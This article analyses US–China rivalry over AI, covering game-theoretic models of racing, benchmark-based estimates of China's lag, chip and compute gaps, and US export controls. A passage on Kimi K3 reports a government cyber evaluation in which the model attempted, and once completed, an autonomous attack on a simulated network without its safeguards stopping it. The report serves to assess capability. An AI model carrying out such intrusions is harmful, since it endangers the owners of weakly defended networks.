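# Great-power competition over AI and the end of American technological dominance

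## What technological dominance means and why its loss might matter

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and to control the chips, data centres, electricity and people they require. It is military, commercial and diplomatic, and private companies do most of the building. The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without a close technological rival for about three decades. The United States still leads in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, but China now follows closely and several other states want AI capacity of their own.

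The narrowing of the American lead affects safety as well as power. A company that wants to spend months testing a dangerous system, or a government that wants to hold one back, has to consider what a rival will do in the meantime. Scholars disagree about whether a smaller lead makes such restraint harder or easier, partly because they use the word "lead" to mean different things.

### The rivalry since 2017

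- July 2017: China's State Council published a national AI plan, with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: the Biden administration imposed export controls (rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it) on advanced AI chips bound for China.
- November 2024: a US congressional commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks.
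- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download and run it.
- October 2025: Washington and Beijing agreed a tariff truce, which now runs to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.
- May and September 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, then in Washington. They agreed, among other things, to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
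- 16 November 2026: the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen. Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Poles, and dominance in one technology

Scholars of international relations describe the distribution of power by counting "poles", or leading powers. A unipolar system has one, with no near equal. A bipolar system has two, as in the Cold War, and a multipolar system has three or more.

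Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, political scientists at Dartmouth College, have defended the view that the world is unipolar for more than twenty years. In *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) they pointed out that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 spenders combined. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) they conceded that American dominance had shrunk over two decades but still put the country safely on top. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to that article, accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but denies that this makes the world unipolar. Some American officials have moved further. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the period of a sole superpower "not normal", a remark that *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026) takes as a sign of the new consensus.

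Much of this disagreement is about how powerful a state must be to count as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth reviewed the competing definitions in a 2016 article in the journal *International Security*. Under Nuno Monteiro's definition, the world is unipolar as long as only one great power can sustain military operations unaided outside its own region. It would stay unipolar even if China's economy were ten times the size of America's, provided China chose not to build such a force. John Mearsheimer's threshold is so low that the world was already multipolar in 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that polarity is too coarse a measure for tracking change, since it only counts the number of poles. They preferred to measure military, economic and technological capacity separately and to ask how fast each gap could close.

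Technological dominance is a lead in a technology and its inputs large enough that one state can set the terms on which others get it. This is narrower than being a pole. The Soviet Union was a pole even though it lagged badly in computing, while the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips is ASML, a company in the Netherlands, which is not a pole. In the 1990s the United States had both general primacy and technological dominance. Brooks and Wohlforth write in their 2023 article that no country since the mid-seventeenth century had been so far ahead in the military, economic and technological realms at once. Because the two coincided, it is easy to talk about "American dominance" as a single thing that the country either keeps or loses entirely.

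### Where a state can lead in AI

AI itself comes apart in the same way. A state can be ahead at any of several layers:

- Chip design and manufacture. American firms, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. The United States can therefore lead in design and still depend for production on an island that China claims.
- Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Companies can rent compute in another country, so a state that cannot buy the best chips may still use them. The rule of November 2026 went after exactly this.
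- Energy. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. One country may run short of chips while the other runs short of power.
- Talent. Researchers move, and they learn from published work. Between 2012 and 2017 the Chinese share of presenters at the conference of AAAI, a leading AI society, rose from 10% to 23% while the American share fell from 41% to 34%. That was well before Chinese models came near American ones.
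- Models. This is probably the easiest layer to copy. A follower can read papers, build on open-weight models, or practise distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Adoption, the use of AI across an economy and its armed forces.

Brooks and Wohlforth's distinction between inputs and outputs helps explain why a country's lead can differ between layers. Chinese spending on research and development rose from $25 billion in 2000 to more than $200 billion in 2011, while American spending rose from $260 billion to $425 billion. In 2016 Brooks and Wohlforth still placed China at a much lower technological level than the United States, because spending takes time to produce skill. With AI, inputs can also understate a follower's technological level, because a follower that copies well gets more out of its inputs than the leader did. A count of chips may therefore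 overstate the leader's advantage in models.

Katzke and Futerman observe in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, even if it did not lead in developing it. If AGI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they expect other states to keep rough military parity through their own development. The inventor would have a decisive lead only if capability jumped suddenly, and by enough to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent.

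At any one layer, the distance between leader and follower can be measured as a calendar lag or a capability gap. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now, and the capability gap is how much more the leader can do today. If the leader gains 10 points a year on some test and the follower trails by 5 points, the lag is six months. If the leader speeds up to 20 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the gap doubles to 10 points. "China is six months behind" can therefore describe very different capability gaps. A third measure, the catch-up time, is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the lag, for example when the follower has less compute than the leader had.

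Formal models often define the gap more broadly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents it as $\Delta$, which includes computing power, research progress and national income. $\Delta$ is 0 at perfect parity and has no upper limit. When both states follow the same strategy, a larger $\Delta$ gives the leader a better chance of winning.

### Racing and restraint as games

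*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account of why two states would race even if both would be safer without a race. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy big enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

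Take two states, A and B, each of which can race (develop AI at full speed) or restrain itself (forgo or delay a capability it could build). The entries show the change in each state's security:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 0, B 0 | A −1, B +1 |
| **A races** | A +1, B −1 | A 0, B 0, and both have paid |

Jervis found this reasoning in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, while if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the railways would cancel each other out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building, but Jervis noticed that it left out the fourth possibility, in which neither side builds.

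AI plausibly makes the dilemma worse than railways did, because AI capability can't be counted. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that, unlike counts of planes and missiles, assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

Whether restraint can hold depends on how each state ranks the four outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would most like to race while the other holds back (1 is a state's best outcome, 4 its worst):

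| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 2, B 2 | A 4, B 1 |
| **A races** | A 1, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same goes for B. So both race and end up with their third choice, although their second, mutual restraint, was available. Jervis adds that this holds for a single round, but that mutual restraint can become rational if the game repeats indefinitely.

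The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts will catch a stag, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the rest get nothing. Here mutual restraint is everybody's first choice:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A 1, B 1 | A 4, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

Only fear can spoil it. Put values on the outcomes for one state: $a$ for mutual restraint, $b$ for racing alone, $c$ for a mutual race and $d$ for restraint while the other races. If the state thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability $p$, then in the stag hunt restraint pays when

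$$p > \frac{c-d}{(a-b)+(c-d)}$$

With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, say $d=-7$, the threshold rises to nine tenths, and a state that trusts its rival fairly well will still race. Jervis thought the harm from being exploited, $d$ here, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In the prisoner's dilemma, $b$ is larger than $a$, so in a single round a state will race however much it trusts its rival.

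Which game describes AI is disputed. Katzke and Futerman argue for the stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", at least for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. They reason that anyone who races because superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces must also accept that a rival might attack to stop the project and that losing control of the system would be ruinous. Racing alone would then be worth less than mutual restraint. The argument depends on accepting both risks, and a government that thinks it can control what it builds has no reason to accept that ranking.

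### The arms-race label

Politicians and journalists often call the whole competition an AI arms race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, closer to electricity than to a weapon. The same scholars accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military applications.

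A missile loses much of its advantage once an adversary has the same missile, but an AI model that speeds up drug research is worth roughly as much to Americans after China has one too. Some of AI's benefits therefore survive parity, which ought to ease tensions. But they also mean that a state gives up more by holding back, because it forgoes growth as well as weapons.

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid that trade-off by arguing that a state could pursue general technological advantage while agreeing not to race to superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems optimistic while the same companies, chips and models serve both purposes.

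Rendall and colleagues describe how the idea of an AI race has taken hold in the United States, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to build it first might prompt China to start racing too.

### Two predictions about a shrinking lead

One prediction, the slack view, is that a smaller lead makes restraint rarer. A leader that is a year ahead can spend some months on safety and keep its lead, but a leader that is three weeks ahead cannot. Jervis made the general argument that states able to withstand being cheated have "a margin of time and error" and need not react to every ambiguous threat. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed,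 Roussel and colleagues similarly find that two states near parity are more likely to race, while a clear leader that fears catastrophe may pause even though the laggard keeps going.

According to the parity view, a smaller lead makes mutual limits attractive because neither state can expect to win. A state that expects to win has little reason to accept limits, and the weaker state has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place. Hatz reports a reading of nuclear history that fits this view. On this reading, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve US dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The treaty is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since it mainly stopped other countries from getting the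 bomb and left the superpowers' own arsenals alone.

The two views partly concern different acts. Slack matters most for what a leader does on its own, and parity for what two rivals might sign, so a shrinking lead could reduce voluntary caution and increase interest in treaties at the same time. In the inequality above, a lead raises both $d$, because the leader survives being cheated, and $b$, because racing alone is more likely to win. The slack view assumes that the change in $d$ matters more, while the parity view gives more importance to $b$. Jervis also argued that a state that becomes invulnerable by outgrowing the others has a secure base from which to exploit them, and that they arm in response.

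A medium-sized lead may be the worst position, because it is too short for the leader to use some of it for safety work but long enough for the leader to still hope to win. The United States could be in that position now, with China close behind in models and further behind in chips.

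## How large the American lead in AI is

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The American lead in chips is much larger, while China is ahead in electricity. It is harder to tell whether the lead in models is shrinking. In October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind. The articles used different benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), and American models had improved in the meantime.

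### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds when the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7.

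China's lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, so China was about eight months behind. In April 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 points in a later table from Epoch AI. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, so the release of Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to about five months.

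Small revisions to the scores matter too. In the earlier table, DeepSeek-V3.2 is 2.2 points below o3. Neither model had changed by the later table, but after a refit of the index the gap is 0.8 points, which is close enough to count as level.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests. In April 2026 it tried DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from exam statistics, in which each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of a correct answer is

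$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates a single ability score for each model by fitting all the results at once. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1260. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high. At the current pace of progress, an eight-month lead is a large gap in capability.

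CAISI belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, so a reader might suspect it of wanting a particular answer. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits how far it could have influenced them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a similar range, six to nine months, in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

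For cyber tasks the estimates are a little lower. A July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, and the gap had shrunk during the year. The institute warned against generalising from this result. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The newer model therefore doesn't show any further narrowing, but the two teams used different tests, and the difference between their figures could easily be noise.

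### Score gaps that look like parity

According to Axios, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. This can still be compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in scores near the top of a test may represent a lot of progress.

The record low in October came from Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of scores on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The best Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 81.1, and the best model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. The Business Times reported that this gap of about 3% was down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But if the scores are read as percentages correct, DeepSeek's model failed 18.9% of the time and Anthropic's 16.6%, so DeepSeek's made about 14% more mistakes. As models approach full marks, the gap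 in scores has to shrink whether or not the follower is catching up. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

Seven weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 points in the index run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one for hallucination (stating false things as fact). Part of the Chinese models' apparent fall comes from the new method, and the 18-point gap can't be compared with gaps from the summer.

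### Open models against closed models

Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, from any country, lagged the best closed ones by about four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This figure is easy to mistake for China's lag behind the United States because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But the two lags can differ, since OpenAI has published open-weight models and Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max without releasing its weights.

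The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the data. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's best estimate must be strictly higher, the lag is six months. A third method converts the average gap of 8 points into time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap is equivalent to about seven months.

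Some press reports mix these figures up. Tom's Hardware takes Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September and extends it to nine months for Chinese models. The nine-month figure is a forecast that assumes tighter rules on chips and distillation will slow those models down. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but this looks like Barry's figure for cyber tasks alone.

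### One pair of models on eight tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. CAISI ran both on the same benchmarks, and the size and even the direction of the gap depend on which row one reads:

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |
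| FrontierScience | expert-level science problems | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software engineering | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead on the combined scale, which gives it about three times the odds of solving a task. The mathematics results alone would put China ahead of the United States, but all four models that CAISI tested scored at least 90% on OTIS-AIME, so that test can hardly distinguish them any more.

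The two software rows are the most informative pair. V4 Pro trails by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Tuning by DeepSeek to well-known tests would produce this pattern, but PortBench also involves a different kind of work, so tuning may not be the whole explanation.

In DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro scores about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's tests, it performs like GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. V4 Pro was therefore two months behind on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight months behind on CAISI's.

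### What distorts the comparisons

Companies outside China also tune their models to benchmarks. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for precisely the benchmarks on which they trail. This would bias the comparison if Chinese companies did more of it, and there is some evidence that they do. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of all ages, since every benchmark is a product of its era. On a test from two years ago, all the models will appear to have caught up with one another.

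Distillation also makes the American lead harder to interpret. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in "aggressive, malicious and targeted" campaigns, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If the accusation is right, the abilities that distilled models show on tests are still real and useful. But those abilities depend partly on access to a stronger model to copy, so a short lag would be weak evidence of how fast China could advance alone or how long it would take to catch up.

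Unreleased models, by contrast, make the American lead look smaller than it is. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. In June 2026, for instance, Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If an American company finishes a model in March but holds it back until June for testing, public measurements show China closing in during those three months, even though the company is as far ahead as before.

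Finally, scores depend on the test harness, meaning the instructions, tools and computing budget that a tester gives the model. This is probably why CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores for the same models. To check that it wasn't handicapping V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. Comparisons within one harness are fairly reliable, much more so than comparisons between the scores that Chinese and American companies publish themselves.

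### What DeepSeek R1 showed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shook stock markets around the world when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first models of this kind in September 2024, so DeepSeek had reproduced a new American technique in about four months.

It had also done so with little computation. R1 took roughly $4\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train and scored 139.3 in the earlier table from Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later, took about $3.5\times10^{26}$ operations, almost ninety times as many, and scored 138.7. R1's reasoning training probably accounts for part of its efficiency, so the comparison somewhat favors R1. Even so, it is good evidence that counting chips can overstate the leader's advantage in models.

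R1 was still about three points behind OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so China had not drawn level. By the end of 2025 the lag was back to about eight months, which means R1 did not begin a steady convergence either. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but there is a real difference between R1 and the Chinese models of 2026, which can do many of the coding and agentic tasks (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own) that American companies earn their money from.

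### What Kimi K3 showed

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

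By mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth place, The Korea Times reported, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. A ranking taken in the week of a Chinese release measures China's lag when it is shortest.

K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together. The first test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and K3 on none. The second test was a simulated company network with a 32-step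 attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. Still, K3 ranked third in general ability but far below third at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This seems plausible, since American companies train their public models to refuse advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good examples to learn from. Nobody has tested this directly on K3, and Moonshot may have put its effort elsewhere.

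For safety, K3's own ability matters as well as its distance from the leader. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it initial access. (The simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.) K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within two weeks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary users get those models with the safeguards on. For someone who wants to break into a network, the practical gap between K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the measured gap.

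### Chips and computing power

The American lead is largest in inputs, such as chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, one of China's most advanced AI chips, performs up to 2 quadrillion operations a second, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion when running a model, 25 times as many. The gap is narrower in memory. The Rubin chip has twice as much, and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. The speed of that transfer often limits how fast a large model runs.

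China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could make enough. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it can't for now, and that a shortage of advanced chips and memory is holding Chinese developers back. New American limits on renting chips abroad make the shortage worse and have reportedly led Z.ai to delay releases.

The shortage of computing power is visible in how much developers use to train a single model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about $10^{25}$ operations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released nine months earlier, took about fifty times as much, although Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Yet the gap in results is much smaller than the gap in computing power. V4 Pro was eight months behind GPT-5, but it performs about as well on CAISI's tests with perhaps a seventh of the training compute. Compute still matters,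 because developers also need it to run experiments and serve customers, and the estimates for single training runs leave out both uses.

### Electricity, researchers, data and money

China's large lead in electricity generation overstates its advantage. Industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and the country has less electricity per person than the United States. Qian's main objection is that power is useless for AI without chips. This is convincing over a period of months but less so over several years, because Chinese chip production could grow, and cheap power would then let the country run large numbers of inefficient chips.

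AI researchers still move mostly from China to the United States. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less computing power for experiments. A few well-known researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin.

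The figure of 87 in 100 covers only people who had left China by 2019. It leaves out those who trained in China and never left, and DeepSeek relied heavily on such people. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, which suggests that a company needs few people to follow the leaders.

China's supposed advantage in data also looks weak. Only about 1.1% of the web is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so laboratories in both countries train their models on much the same mostly Western internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from specialised tasks and feedback, would take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Chinese laboratories still buy some of the data for that stage from outside.

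The United States also has a financial advantage. Anthropic's annual revenue rate has passed $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. China has more than 1,100 large language models, whose developers are in a price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thinks the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. Low prices help Chinese companies win customers but leave them less money to spend on their next models.

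### Adoption

The size of the American lead depends greatly on whether one counts revenue or use. The Business Times reported that American companies take in far more money, while Chinese companies are closing the gap in user numbers with cheaper models. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost, performance, security and adoption. By April 2026, DeepSeek had become cheaper, at least below the frontier. CAISI considered only one American model, the small GPT-5.4 mini, a fair match for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on ability and price, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

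Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Cloutier and colleagues put this at twice the volume that OpenAI's interface for developers handled at the end of March. Not all of Fireworks' tokens come from Chinese models, and the two figures are some months apart, so the comparison is better evidence of demand for open models in general than of demand for Chinese ones. Some of that demand comes from foreign governments and companies.

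Qian thinks that American policymakers exaggerate the threat by adding China's advantages together. When benchmarks show China behind, people reply that it has more electricity or more users, so no American lead ever seems large enough to allow a slowdown. She is probably right about a pause of a few months, because neither advantage would improve a model's abilities much in that time. But both matter to a state that cares about growth or military strength over a decade.

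| Layer | Who leads | By how much | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models overall | United States | About 8 months in April 2026 (CAISI); 7 on average in 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | No steady trend; the lag drops with each big Chinese release and then grows |
| Models, cyber tasks | United States | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 (Clark); later 6 to 7 (Barry); both compare open with closed models | Narrowed in early 2026, unclear since |
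| Cost below the frontier | China | V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 tests (CAISI) | Towards China |
| AI chips | United States | Up to 25 times the speed per chip, 5 times the memory bandwidth (Tom's Hardware) | Huawei is improving, but Chinese access to foreign chips is tightening |
| Training compute | United States | Grok 4 used about 50 times as much as V4 Pro (Epoch AI) | DeepSeek's runs more than doubled from R1 to V4 Pro, from a low base |
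| Electricity | China | About twice the total, but less per person (Qian) | Of little use to China until it has more chips |
| Researchers | United States | 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers stayed from 2019 to 2025 (Qian) | Mostly steady, with some prominent returns |
| Money | United States | Pay roughly 8 times as high (Qian) | A price war is holding back Chinese profits |
| Adoption | United States in revenue | Anthropic alone above $65 billion a year (Cloutier and colleagues) | Towards China in user numbers |

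## How export controls and other denials work, and how China answers them

The United States has its largest lead in chips, and since 2022 it has tried to protect that lead by controlling who can buy them. The controls began with sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. They later spread to foreign factories that use American equipment and, in November 2026, to data centres in third countries that rent chips to Chinese companies. China has responded by developing its own chips and more efficient models, and by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

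### How a chip comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, needs a number that separates AI chips from ordinary ones. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so including the number's length in TPP lets BIS compare chips that work in different formats. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A weaker chip can also need one if its performance per square millimetre is high enough, because otherwise a buyer could wire many small chips together to get the same performance.

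Exports that require a licence are sometimes still allowed. BIS reviews some applications case by case and refuses nearly all others under a "presumption of denial". By changing which policy applies, it can open or close the Chinese market without changing the threshold for requiring a licence. The figures below are based on Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed, trillion bytes a second | Sales to China |
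|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8 | Presumption of denial |

TPP counts only arithmetic, the limiting factor in training. Serving users often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, because it has to read the model's parameters again for each token it produces. If a model has 40 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the H20 can read them at most 100 times a second for a single user, and the A100 about 50 times, although the A100 does twice as much arithmetic. (Real systems serve many users with each reading, so they produce far more tokens in total.) Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the TPP threshold, yet it was better for this purpose than the A100, which was above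 the threshold.

When a Chinese developer with too few chips trains a large model, it has less capacity to run experiments and serve customers. It must then delay the model, limit users' access or pay more for older chips.

### Foreign factories and chipmaking tools

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made items if they are the direct product of certain American technology, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so BIS can require TSMC to get a licence before shipping chips to a Chinese designer.

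In October 2023, for example, BIS listed two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to supply these entities. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* applied the same method to more chipmaking equipment.

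Controls on chipmaking tools matter because China could otherwise build the chip factories itself. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's largest foundry, therefore has to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

Foundries can't always tell what a customer's chip is for, so in January 2025 BIS told them to treat a chip as a controlled AI chip, unless someone shows otherwise, if it uses 16-nanometre technology (about ten years old) or better. Until November 2026 an independent packaging company could often vouch for a Chinese designer's chip, but BIS then removed that option. According to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, TSMC and Samsung paused some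 deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences. The pause covered some smartphone chips, which have little to do with frontier AI. An industry source expected Washington to license those, but with delays.

### From the first controls to the H200

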